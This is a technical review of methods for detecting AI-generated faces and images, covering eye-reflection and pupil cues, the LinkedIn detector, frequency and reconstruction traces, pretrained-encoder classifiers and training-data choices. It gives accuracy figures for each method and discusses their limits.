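Early StyleGAN faces had visible faults. The two halves of the face might not match, the eyes could be different colours, and the light reflected in them could be missing or appear as a plain white blob. *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (Hu, Li and Lyu, 2020) reports that StyleGAN2 eliminated the asymmetry and the mismatched eye colours. The survey *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022) reports that StyleGAN2 also largely corrected the white blobs.

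StyleGAN2 still did not make the reflections in the two eyes agree. When a person faces the camera and the lights are far away, both eyes see the same scene, so the bright spots on them should have nearly the same shape. Hu and colleagues wrote a program that finds the iris of each eye, keeps only the brightest pixels and lays one set over the other. It divides the area where the spots overlap by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Real FFHQ portraits mostly scored much higher than StyleGAN2 faces. The comparison needs both eyes to reflect the same lights, so a lamp close to the face, or one reflected in only one eye, may make a real photograph look generated. The method cannot be used when the eyes show no reflections.

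Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) used the shape of the pupils to detect generated faces in *Eyes Tell All*. A real pupil is nearly circular and looks like an ellipse from an angle, but GANs often gave pupils ragged edges. Their program outlines each pupil, fits the closest ellipse and measures how well the two shapes agree within 4 pixels of the edge. On 1,600 real FFHQ faces and 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces, this gave an AUC of 0.91. They tested only pictures in which the program could find the pupils, so the figure doesn't cover faces with sunglasses or closed eyes. Eye diseases that distort the pupil can also cause false positives.

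The tests of reflections and pupils both used pictures 1,024 pixels wide. On a 400-pixel profile picture, the 4-pixel band around the pupil would shrink to about a pixel and a half, and compression would blur it further. I therefore expect both cues to be weak on most social media pictures, although neither experiment measured this.

The evidence is less direct for newer generators. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for people who check images by eye, lists misaligned and non-circular pupils among the possible signs, so these faults persisted after StyleGAN. But it also includes a generated close-up of an eye with no obvious fault, and a real photograph of Joe Biden in which his eyes look hollow only because the resolution is low.

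Faults outside the face can be easier to see. Yang and colleagues' annotators agreed that 60.1% of the GAN pictures they examined had clear defects, such as glasses that merged with the skin, earrings that merged with the ear, or impossible hats and collars. The researchers describe images from diffusion models as free of these problems. That isn't true of all diffusion images, but a perfect earring is still very little evidence of where a picture came from.

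| Cue | Generators that show it | Newer generators | Common causes of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes at fixed points | StyleGAN, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, Generated.photos | Absent from diffusion models | Cropping, tilting, tightly framed real portraits |
| Asymmetry, mismatched eye colours | Early StyleGAN | Gone since StyleGAN2 | Looking for a fault that newer models have fixed |
| Mismatched reflections | StyleGAN2 | Unclear | Nearby or one-sided light, small pictures |
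| Irregular pupils | StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 | Present in some images, absent from others | Eye disease, hidden eyes, small pictures |

Current multimodal language models mention other signs. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 19 models gave 3,738 written reasons for their verdicts. The most common sign was an overly smooth face, mentioned in 49.4% of the reasons, followed by skin texture in 45.4%. The models may not have reached their verdicts for these reasons. One model correctly identified a picture as generated but named the wrong generator, and one of the three best models described a generated portrait as natural with a confidence of 95.

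### LinkedIn's detector for GAN and diffusion faces

Researchers can train a network on faces from many generators and let it find a cue, instead of choosing one in advance. Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild*, did this with 120,000 real LinkedIn profile photos and 105,900 images from ten generators, five GANs and five diffusion models. The real photos varied widely in size and quality, and came from accounts that had been active on at least 30 days without setting off LinkedIn's fake-account detectors. Of the generated images, 19,000 showed cars, bedrooms, cats or other subjects instead of human faces.

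For training, the team used 30,000 real profile photos and 30,000 generated faces:

- 15,000 from the first three versions of StyleGAN
- 7,500 from DALL-E 2
- 7,500 from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, half from each

They resized every picture to 512 × 512 pixels and passed it through EfficientNet-B1, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. They left that network unchanged and trained only the layers that turn its output into a score. They tested the system on 5,000 new faces from the generators in the training set, 5,000 from four other generators, and 13,750 real photos. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5%, which means wrongly flagging about 69 of those real photos.

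The detector caught 98.0% of faces from known generators and 84.5% of those from unknown ones.

| Generator | Type | In training | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | GAN | yes | 98.9% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | yes | 99.5% |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN | yes | 99.9% |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | yes | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | diffusion | yes | 93.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | diffusion | yes | 94.9% |
| EG3D | GAN | no | 99.5% |
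| Generated.photos | GAN | no | 95.4% |
| Midjourney | diffusion | no | 19.4% |

The 84.5% average overstates how well the detector did on unknown generators. Stable Diffusion XL, the remaining unknown generator, has no separate figure, but even perfect recall on it would bring the unweighted average of the four to only 78.6%, so the test set must have contained relatively few Midjourney faces. EG3D is a three-dimensional relative of StyleGAN, so the 99.5% recall on it shows that the detector can handle a new member of a family it was trained on. Midjourney's 19.4% is the better guide to how the detector would do on an unfamiliar diffusion model. Aniano Porcile and colleagues suggest adding the missed generators to the training set, which would probably help with those generators but not with new ones.

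Recall fell on small images, though training the detector at the same size helped. When the team shrank the test images and enlarged them again, a detector trained at 512 pixels lost recall quickly. When they trained and tested at the same size, recall was 91.9% at 128 × 128 pixels and 44.1% at 32 × 32. Compression lowered recall less. After training on uncompressed images and JPEGs of various qualities, the detector caught 94.3% of generated faces at a quality factor of 80 and 88.0% at 60. All these figures were measured with the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%, so they do not show how many real photos a platform would flag if it used one threshold for every size and quality.

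This test was harder than most. A detector that uses regular patterns in an image's frequencies had caught about 90% of generated images in its developers' tests. On the LinkedIn collection, it caught 23.8% of faces from the known generators, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Aniano Porcile and colleagues think it did worse because their real photos were varied.

### Did it learn something about faces?

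The team argues that the detector found a structural property of generated faces rather than a pixel trace. A property shared by all generated faces would survive re-posting and might also appear in faces from future generators.

The detector caught none of the generated pictures without faces, even those from generators it was trained on, which is evidence that it relies on cues in the face. If it relied on pixel traces, it should have caught some, because a generator that leaves a trace in a face probably leaves one in a car as well.

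But the researchers consider a simpler explanation most likely. Some of the real profile photos contained no face, while every generated picture in the training set did, so the detector could learn that a picture without a face was always real. A detector that combined this shortcut with an ordinary pixel trace would also have scored 0% on generated cars, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

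Tests with upside-down faces give better evidence. People are much worse at judging a face when it is upside down, and the team tested whether the detector was too. Its recall fell from 98.0% to 77.7% on upside-down faces but did not change when the faces were mirrored left to right. Turning a picture upside down leaves most of its fine pixel statistics intact, so a detector that used only those should have done about as well as before, and the arrangement of the picture evidently affects the score.

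Still, the shortcut could explain part of this drop. A network trained only on upright faces may not respond to an upside-down one as a face, and would then tend to classify it as "real". Alignment could also contribute. Half of the generated training faces came from StyleGAN, which puts the eyes in fixed positions, and these survive shrinking, compression and mirroring but not being turned upside down. Alignment can't be the only cue the detector uses, since it also caught 99.2% of DALL-E 2 faces and 99.5% of EG3D faces with random head poses.

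A map of the pixels that most affected the detector's score highlighted the face and other areas of skin. This rules out the possibility that the detector mainly used the background, but the map would look the same if the detector used pixel-level traces in the skin.

The detector caught only about a fifth of Midjourney's faces, which is the strongest evidence that it had not learned a general property of generated faces. It more likely learned several cues, some of them about faces, that held for the generators in its training set. Retraining it with real photos that all show faces would remove the shortcut, and repeating the upside-down test separately for each generator would show how much alignment contributed.

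The team could publish the model's details only because LinkedIn had already replaced it. The results therefore describe a retired detector and generators from 2023 or earlier.

### Face detectors since 2025

*Self-Supervised Learning for Detecting AI-Generated Faces as Anomalies* (2025) describes a network that learns only from real photographs, through tasks that teach it features of cameras and human faces. It then treats pictures that don't fit as anomalies. In principle, this should help it detect faces from generators that are new to it, because it never learns any one generator's trace. The choice of training photographs matters more, though, because a real photograph with an unusual filter or camera could also look like an anomaly.

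Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Eyes Betray AI*, also examined the eyes, but compared them between people. When two people in a photograph look at each other, each person's gaze should fit the positions of both heads. To teach a multimodal detector this, the team had an image model redraw only the eyes in real photographs of such pairs. After training, the detector's balanced accuracy on these edited photographs rose from 86.4% to 99.9%.

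The gain on wholly generated pictures was much smaller. On 198 images of people interacting, balanced accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.5%. The detector caught 151 of 165 generated images, up from 134, but it also flagged 16 of the 33 real photographs, one more than before. A false positive rate of nearly half would make the detector unusable for screening, although 33 photographs are too few for a precise estimate. The cue also works only when there are at least two people in the picture, which most profile photos don't have.

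Other recent detectors train on faces without relying on a particular facial feature. The layer-masking detector from *Generalizable Deepfake Detection Based on Forgery-aware Layer Masking and Multi-artifact Subspace Decomposition* had an equal error rate of 10.7% on wholly generated faces. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it would misclassify about one in nine generated faces and one in nine real ones. Its test faces came from older generators such as StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

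Jiang and colleagues tried to build a detector that can report when it is unsure. For each possible answer, the network produces an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. With K possible answers, its uncertainty is

u = K / (total evidence + K)

With two possible answers, the uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and falls to 0.1 with 18 units of evidence. An unfamiliar face should produce little evidence and so high uncertainty, which would let a platform have a person check it instead of trusting the score.

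This worked on older generators that the detector had not trained on. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 5 percentage points, compared with 62 for the 2019 detector. On 1,000 faces from FLUX.2, however, the gap was about 35 points. About a third of those answers were wrong, so the gap would be about this size if the detector was almost completely confident in every answer.

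## Looking for pixel traces and using pretrained image models

Many detectors ignore the face and look for marks that a generator leaves in any picture. Others pass the picture through a large image model trained for a different purpose and classify its numerical output. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds on images of mixed subjects, only a small share of which show faces.

### Traces of enlargement

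A generator enlarges a small grid of numbers, often doubling its width and height at each step. A common way to double a row is to insert a zero after every value and run a small filter that fills the gaps from neighbouring values. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, showed that this puts a copy of the picture's coarse structure among its finest details.

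The proof uses the spectrum, which describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency ω = 0 is constant brightness. At ω = π, the wave alternates between light and dark at every pixel, which is the fastest change that pixels can show. For a row of samples x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, the spectrum is

X(ω) = Σ x(n) e^(−iωn)

After the zeros go in, sample n sits at position 2n. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new spectrum is

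X′(ω) = Σ x(n) e^(−iω·2n) = X(2ω)

The spectrum X repeats every 2π, so X(2ω) repeats every π, and the content at frequency 0 also appears at π. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the copy around π, the highest frequency, is strong.

Inserting zeros into a row of constant brightness, 5, 5, 5, 5, gives 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which is a constant 2.5 plus a wave that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5. The filter has to remove that wave. If it fills each gap with half of each neighbour, the row is 5 everywhere. But generators often learn their filters in training, which doesn't guarantee that the weights are exactly right. With weights of 0.4, the row becomes 5, 4, 5, 4, which still alternates by 0.5 around 4.5. This appears as a faint checkerboard in a picture and as isolated peaks in its spectrum.

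Generators that enlarge images by inserting zeros can leave too much fine detail. According to *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), the usual 3 × 3 pixel filters are too small to correct this across such a wide band of frequencies. Generators that interpolate instead leave too little fine detail, so a detector can look for either fault. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) attributes the differences at the highest frequencies to the last enlargement, since earlier steps work at resolutions too low to contain those frequencies.

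Earlier upsampling steps can still leave peaks at lower frequencies. Zhang and colleagues show bright spots at half the top frequency in the spectrum of a face that a GAN made by altering a photograph. If the second-to-last doubling left a pattern that alternated from pixel to pixel, it would appear at this frequency, because the last doubling would stretch it to repeat every four pixels.

To test whether a detector can use the trace, they trained one classifier on the pixels of real and GAN-made horses and another on the spectra of the same pictures. On 14 kinds of subject from the same GAN, the spectrum classifier averaged 92.9% accuracy and the pixel classifier 81.2%. They then trained a spectrum classifier with simulated fakes in place of the GAN's pictures. These were real photographs passed through a network with the same kind of enlarging layers. This classifier averaged 94.0%, so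 the enlarging layers alone seem to leave enough of a trace. However, a spectrum classifier trained on real and GAN-made apples instead of horses reached only 57.1%. The researchers note that the original apple photographs had been heavily compressed and had little fine detail.

Shrinking a picture removes the trace because a row with half as many pixels can only hold waves up to ω = π/2 on the old scale, and the copy's strongest part is at π. In the example, a program that halves the row by averaging pairs turns 5, 4, 5, 4 into 4.5, 4.5. If a generator's last step went from 512 to 1,024 pixels, shrinking the picture to 512 removes the whole band that this step added. Shrinking it to 400 pixels, a common size for profile pictures, also removes the peaks at half the top frequency. Enlarging the picture again doesn't restore what was lost.

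JPEG compression also rounds fine detail most coarsely, and the two together can make a detector miss almost every generated image. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested a 2024 detector that relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, another trace of enlargement. It caught 74.9% of the generated images in a mixed collection, but only 0.2% after the images had gone through social media apps. It still classified 99.8% of the photographs correctly, because it was labelling almost every image as real.

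### Reconstructing the image

Stable Diffusion and many other diffusion models remove noise from a small grid of numbers instead of from the full picture. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into such a grid, and the decoder turns a grid back into a picture. Every image such a model generates comes from its decoder. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) uses this to detect generated images without training a classifier.

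1. Pass the image x through the encoder and decoder to get a reconstruction, D(E(x)).
2. Measure how far the reconstruction is from the original. AEROBLADE compares the responses of an object-recognition network to the two pictures, which works better than comparing them pixel by pixel.
3. Repeat with the autoencoder of every generator on hand, and keep the smallest error.
4. Flag the image if that error is below a threshold.

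Generated images have smaller reconstruction errors because a decoder can produce only some of all possible pictures. The autoencoder can reproduce an image that came from its decoder almost exactly. A photograph is usually not a picture the decoder can produce, so the autoencoder replaces it with something close that lacks some of the fine detail.

The team tested AEROBLADE on mixed images from three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney and one of Kandinsky. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of each generator's images. But it needs a suitable autoencoder. With only Kandinsky's, average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 54, barely better than guessing. Midjourney hasn't published its autoencoder, but Stable Diffusion 2's was evidently similar enough to work almost perfectly on Midjourney's images.

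An autoencoder reproduces flat areas, such as a plain wall, well even in a real photograph, so a real photograph with little detail can have as small a reconstruction error as a generated image. A selfie smoothed by a beauty filter and then compressed might therefore be a false positive.

Later results are much worse. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, ran AEROBLADE on OpenFake, a collection with images from 34 generators, and got an average AUC of 0.389. An AUC below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate photographs as more likely to be generated than the generated images. A missing autoencoder can't fully explain this, because the AUC was only 0.267 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose autoencoder was one of the three in the original method. Perhaps OpenFake's photographs are unusually easy to reconstruct, but the comparison doesn't test that.

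Reconstructing an image with the full noise-removal process doesn't seem to help. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer found that accuracy fell as they used more of its steps. They also tested DIRE, an earlier detector that trains a classifier on the difference between an image and its full reconstruction. It flagged nearly every picture as generated, including real photographs. They suspect the classifier had learned to rely on file format, because DIRE's developers had apparently saved the difference images as JPEGs for photographs and as PNGs for generated pictures.

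Reconstruction error can show which parts of a picture were generated if it is mapped instead of averaged into a single score. Areas that Stable Diffusion had redrawn inside real photographs showed up as patches of low error. In principle, this could help with partly edited faces, though the redrawn areas in the published examples are randomly placed rectangles.

Sonoda and Srinivasan propose a test that doesn't need a generator. They add fine noise to the image and compare its CLIP features before and after. The features of generated images tend to change less. The method had an average AUC of 0.881 on OpenFake and ran ten to a hundred times faster than most other detectors that need no training.

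### Classifying the features of a pretrained model

CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called features, which are similar for pictures with similar descriptions. In 2023 Ojha and colleagues left this encoder unchanged, or "frozen", and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The usual form is

score = σ(w · f + b)

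where f is the list of features, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only w and b.

This takes little compute because the encoder has to process each training picture only once. It also limits how much the classifier can learn about one generator's peculiarities. *SSAFE* (2026) uses the same method with a newer encoder and focuses on choosing the training images.

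CLIP is no longer a good basis for a detector. In the AEROBLADE experiments, Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector caught between 20.5% and 59.6% of generated images, depending on the generator, at a false positive rate of 5%. Newer encoders do far better. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on photographs and on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on four web collections that mix real and generated images. The generated images in Chameleon and CommunityAI come from AI art communities, and those in WildRF and SocialRF come from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter. The figures are balanced accuracy.

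| Frozen encoder | Chameleon | CommunityAI | WildRF | SocialRF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.2% | 63.6% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| DINOv2 | 60.8% | 58.3% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| Perception Encoder | 95.9% | 97.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| DINOv3 | 91.4% | 94.8% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 94.0% |

Perception Encoder was trained on captioned images, as CLIP was, while DINOv3 was trained on images alone. The best specialised detector in the comparison averaged 85.0%. On WildRF, the Perception Encoder classifier caught 99.4% of generated images but also flagged 32% of the photographs, a serious problem that balanced accuracy doesn't show.

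A plain classifier may not make full use of these features. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that real and generated images are more clearly separated locally in Perception Encoder's features than in DINOv3's, even though DINOv3 scores higher with a plain classifier. Because Perception Encoder puts images and text in the same feature space, the paper's method uses text features as the classifier's weights instead of randomly initialized ones.

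Zhou and colleagues think the newer encoders are so much better because their training data included many AI-generated pictures, which spread across the web from 2023 on. The researchers compared generated images with a pool of words, without training any classifier. Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, another recent model, matched the images most closely with "AI generated", while the original CLIP matched them with words like "portrait" and "modern design".

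Their other main test compared the usual DINOv3 with a version trained only on satellite photographs. A classifier detected 12.1% of Chameleon's generated images using the satellite version and 89.5% using the usual one. But satellite photographs don't show faces or living rooms either, so AI-generated pictures are just one of many things missing from that version's training. Training the same model on web pictures from before 2022 would be a fairer test.

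One of their own results also suggests that better encoders help even without much exposure to generated pictures. SigLIP 2 came out in 2025, but they believe its training pictures date from 2022. As expected, it didn't match generated images with "AI generated". But a simple classifier on its features still averaged 82.2% on the four web collections, close to the 84.2% for MetaCLIP 2.

Compression and re-posting weaken these detectors, though much less than they weaken the one based on neighbouring pixels. After the images passed through social media apps, the DINOv3 classifier's recall on the mixed collection fell from 93.0% to 71.2%, and Perception Encoder's fell from 94.9% to 68.5%. Photographing or scanning the images from a screen or print lowered recall to 64.7% and 54.8%, respectively.

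They also often fail to flag real photographs that a model has altered. When someone passes a real photograph through a diffusion model's autoencoder and changes nothing else, the DINOv3 classifier calls the result generated at most 8% of the time. Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose, since the person in the photograph is real. A bigger concern for face swaps is that the classifier was right on only 45% to 61% of photographs in which a model had redrawn one area. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to averaging over the whole image, which can let the unaltered parts outweigh the edit.

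### What fine-tuning gains and risks

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself. A popular method, LoRA, keeps each of the model's large weight matrices W and adds a small correction:

W_new = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so they contain few adjustable numbers. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits the changes the correction can make.

Zhou and colleagues found that this made their detectors worse. With a rank of 8, balanced accuracy on Chameleon fell from 95.9% to 63.5% for Perception Encoder and from 91.4% to 71.8% for DINOv3. They attribute the drop to the encoder adapting to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only generator in the training data, and losing general knowledge.

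Qi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PatchHead*, used the same method and rank with a smaller DINOv3 model and an ordinary classifier, and got 91.3% on Chameleon. The training images are probably the main reason for the difference in results. Zhou and colleagues used photographs and generated images from separate sources, without augmentation. Qi and colleagues paired each photograph with its own reconstruction from Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, so that both showed the same scene, and randomly compressed and resized the images. An encoder with more freedom can more closely fit both the traces of generation and any shortcuts in the training images.

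Fine-tuning may be most useful for smaller encoders. Zhou and colleagues' frozen DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, a simple classifier on a frozen DINOv3 of the smaller size that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned reached only 59.8% on Chameleon. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole gap of about 31 points between the two experiments with the smaller model, because they also used different training images and read out different features. Fine-tuning is still worth trying for someone who can't run the 7-billion-parameter model, provided that the training pairs match and a collection of web images is set aside to check whether fine-tuning has made detection worse.

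### Judging the patches

DINOv3 and similar encoders divide a picture into small square patches and compute features for each one, plus a summary of the whole picture. Most detectors classify that summary, which may reflect the picture's subject more than how it was made. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* trained a whole-image classifier on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats. Its accuracy collapsed, so it had mostly learned to tell cats from dogs. The paper's own detector compares the features of a picture's patches with those from reference photographs, and it stayed accurate when the animals were swapped.

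PatchHead, the August 2026 detector from Qi and colleagues, returns the patch features to their original two-dimensional layout. A small filter combines each patch with its eight neighbours, and a second layer mixes the features. The detector then averages the results over the picture and turns them into a score. This adds only 0.08% to the computation.

PatchHead averaged 94.6% balanced accuracy on nine collections of mixed images, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier detector. An ordinary classifier on the summary reached 93.9% with the same DINOv3 model, training images and fine-tuning, so most of the gain doesn't come from the patches. When the researchers shuffled the patches before the filter, PatchHead still reached 94.3%. The layout therefore added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. One of the nine collections has no real photographs,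 so its 99.4% is a true positive rate and doesn't measure false positives. On the four collections from the web, PatchHead scored between 89.4% and 94.6%.

It reached 98.7% on a test that mixed real portraits with wholly generated faces from StyleGAN. StyleGAN is an old generator, and the real portraits come from FFHQ, so this is weak evidence of how well it would do on current profile pictures.

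The score for each patch also depends on the rest of the picture, because the encoder uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between patches. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one square of a photograph was replaced with its reconstruction, a DINOv3 detector's patch scores changed almost as much outside the square as inside it. A map of patch scores could therefore highlight the wrong part of a face-swapped photograph.

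Their solution is to train the detector on two mixtures of the same photograph and its reconstruction, with different patches replaced in each. Patches that are identical in both mixtures show how much the surroundings alone change the scores. Training rewards the detector when the scores of the replaced patches change more than that. Average balanced accuracy was 96.4% on eight standard collections of mixed images and 93.7% on three collections from the web.

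PE-SMP, from November 2026, uses patches differently. It averages their features from a late layer of a frozen Perception Encoder and treats the result as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Its developers had noticed that generated images of almost any subject are shifted in a similar direction from real ones, with smaller differences that depend on the subject. So they sorted the training images into 16 groups by content and gave each group two reference directions, rᵢ for real and fᵢ for generated. For an image with direction z, the score is

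s = Σ gᵢ · [angle(z, rᵢ) − angle(z, fᵢ)]

The weight gᵢ is larger for groups whose content resembles the image. A positive score means that the image is closer to the generated references, and the detector flags it. (Before the comparison, a small network may also turn z by up to 30 degrees.)

PE-SMP, trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored between 95.0% and 98.3% on the same four web collections that Zhou and colleagues used. Its developers compare it with much weaker detectors, which makes its improvement look very large, but the gain over simple classifiers built on pretrained models is smaller. PE-SMP averages 96.5% on the four collections, compared with 94.0% for the simple classifier on the largest DINOv3. On Chameleon, it gets 96.1%, while Zhou and colleagues' plain Perception Encoder classifier had already reached 95.9%.

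Much of PE-SMP's advantage over a simple classifier on the same features comes from a better-placed threshold. Across seven collections, the simple classifier ranked images almost as well, with an average precision of 99.0 against PE-SMP's 99.7. But it recognised only 77.4% of real photographs, while PE-SMP recognised 96.4%. The better threshold helps anyone who has no labelled images for setting a new one.

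It may also be fragile. Accuracy on Chameleon drops to 63.6% with 4 groups instead of 16, and to 73.9% with 64, although average precision stays near 99 throughout. The published settings did best on Chameleon. If the developers chose them for that reason, the Chameleon result somewhat overstates how well the method works, and the built-in threshold can't be relied on for other photographs.

Trained on ProGAN images, PE-SMP correctly classified 99.5% of StyleGAN faces and FFHQ portraits. A version trained only on images of cars, cats, chairs and horses reached 93.1% on face swaps from an older collection, which is surprisingly good given how badly whole-image features did on local edits.

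### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model can serve as a detector without special training. Its image encoder turns the picture into patch features, and another layer converts these into the same form as the words of a prompt. The language model then processes the converted features together with a prompt such as "Is this a photograph or an AI-generated image?" and writes an answer.

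The user can get a score by asking the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. Some systems also expose the probabilities of possible next words, and comparing those for "real" and "generated" gives a finer scale than a stated confidence, which tends to be a round number. Developers can also fine-tune the model on labelled pictures, as Kim and colleagues did for gaze.

Besides skin texture and other visual detail, the model can use general knowledge. For example, it may detect that the letters on a name badge don't form words, or that a politician is wearing the uniform of an army they never served in. If the prompt includes the post that came with the picture, the model can compare the two. Such cues often survive resizing and compression that would erase a pixel trace.

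They are less useful for a plain headshot, which may have no text, no hands and no recognisable person. Knowledge of the world can also mislead, because real photographs sometimes show improbable things. Recent models do well on some tests with portraits, but it is doubtful that they do as well on pictures in circulation.

Zhou and colleagues' results give some indirect support for cues other than pixel traces. One of their test collections includes images made from deliberately surreal prompts, and its makers processed both these and the photographs to disrupt fine detail. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the 2019 detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the same images, but using Perception Encoder's features, averaged about 88%, so the features evidently kept something that the processing hadn't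 destroyed. But the experiment didn't involve a language model, and a surreal scene is much easier to detect than an ordinary face.

### Signals, survival and cost

The accuracy and recall figures in this table are for mixed images.

| Method | Signal | Survival under resizing and compression | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling traces | Peaks or gaps at high frequencies, relations between neighbouring pixels | Poor: halving the size removes the top band, and recall of one detector fell from 74.9% to 0.2% after social media apps | Very low: a Fourier transform and a small classifier |
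| Autoencoder reconstruction | Unusually small reconstruction error | Varies with the generator and the way of measuring the error | Moderate: one pass through each autoencoder, plus a network to compare the pictures |
| Frozen encoder with a simple classifier | General features of real and generated pictures | Fair: recall with DINOv3 fell from 93.0% to 71.2% after social media apps | One pass through the encoder, which can have billions of parameters; training is cheap |
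| Fine-tuned DINOv3 with PatchHead | Patch features combined with their neighbours | Good in simulation: 94.6% accuracy unprocessed, 91.4% at JPEG quality 60, 94.6% after resizing, but 85.0% after blurring | One pass through a smaller encoder; training took one consumer graphics card |
| PE-SMP | Direction of averaged patch features, compared by type of content | Good in simulation: 98.6% accuracy unprocessed, 93.2% at JPEG quality 50, above 98% at half size | One pass through a large encoder, plus a small classifier |
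| Multimodal language model | Visual detail, visible mistakes, knowledge of the world | Large mistakes survive, fine texture does not | Usually the highest: a full language model for every picture |

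## Choosing the training images

The choice of training images can matter more than the choice of detector. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, a CLIP-based detector trained on ProGAN images had a balanced accuracy of 45.2% on mixed images. The same design reached 73.9% after training on fakes the researchers made from real photographs. Most of the evidence in this section comes from mixed images, so the exact figures may not carry over to faces.

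### More generators

For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million generated images. They downloaded 4,763 text-to-image diffusion models, many of them variants of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and made about 400 images with each. The remaining images came from other open models, including several StyleGANs, and 11 commercial models.

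Researchers measured the effect of adding generators by training detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 diffusion models, keeping the total at 100,000 images. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then began to level off. With 3,333 generators, the training set had only about 30 images from each, yet the detector performed better than those trained on thousands of images from each of a few generators. Detection of GAN images also improved, although the training set contained none.

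A detector probably doesn't need training images from a thousand generators. One trained on images from 19 models of varied design did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on images from 4,763 diffusion models, with less than half as many images. Training on both sets did better still. Adding a GAN or an autoregressive model is therefore likely to help more than adding another Stable Diffusion variant.

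Even the best detector from this work was only 89.2% accurate on 21 generators outside its training set, with an average precision of 98.7. Park and Owens consider such error rates too high for many critical uses.

The choice of images from each generator also matters. Cao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion to produce hard examples and compared them with ordinary images from the same model. The ordinary images raised average balanced accuracy on five collections by 4.6 points, and the hard examples raised it by 13.1.

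Other collections draw on images that people post. WildFake (2024) gathers pictures that users of Midjourney and the model-sharing site Civitai shared. These are closer to what circulates online, but the collector can't always tell which model made them, so it is hard to reserve one generator's images for testing. So-Fake (2025) covers 45 generation and editing methods, up to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. It takes pictures from X, Instagram, Bluesky and Reddit as well as research collections. It also labels edited photographs separately from wholly generated images, which is more useful for a profile-photo detector than the number of methods.

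### Making fakes from real photographs

A detector's builder can regenerate each real photograph instead of collecting fakes. This gives the photograph and its copy the same subject and size, and removes several of the shortcuts described earlier, such as mismatched file formats.

B-Free, the method in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm*, does this with a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 meant for repainting parts of a picture.

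1. Take 51,517 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and crop each to the largest central square.
2. Give the model a photograph and an empty mask, so that there is nothing to repaint. The model still runs its noise-removal steps and returns a new image with the same content.
3. Make further versions in which the model replaces one object with another of the same kind, such as a dog with a different dog, or of a different kind.
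4. For each of these three versions, make another with the original background pixels put back. This gives six fakes per photograph, 309,102 in all.
5. Train on equal numbers of real and generated images, using crops instead of resizing.

The researchers then varied how they made the fakes and tested on images from Synthbuster (a collection with matched real photographs), two newer generators and social media. AUC and balanced accuracy are averages over this mix of images.

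| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Copied with the autoencoder only | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Autoencoder copies, plus replaced objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
| Regenerated with the noise-removal steps | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated, plus objects of the same kind | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Regenerated, plus objects of other kinds | 0.990 | 95.2% |
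| All of these, plus scaling, noise and other augmentation | 0.993 | 96.4% |

The detector trained on caption-based fakes already ranked images well, so much of its low accuracy came from a misplaced threshold. Training on matched pairs mainly corrected that threshold. The noise-removal steps added less than a point alone, but about 8 points once the training set included images with replaced objects.

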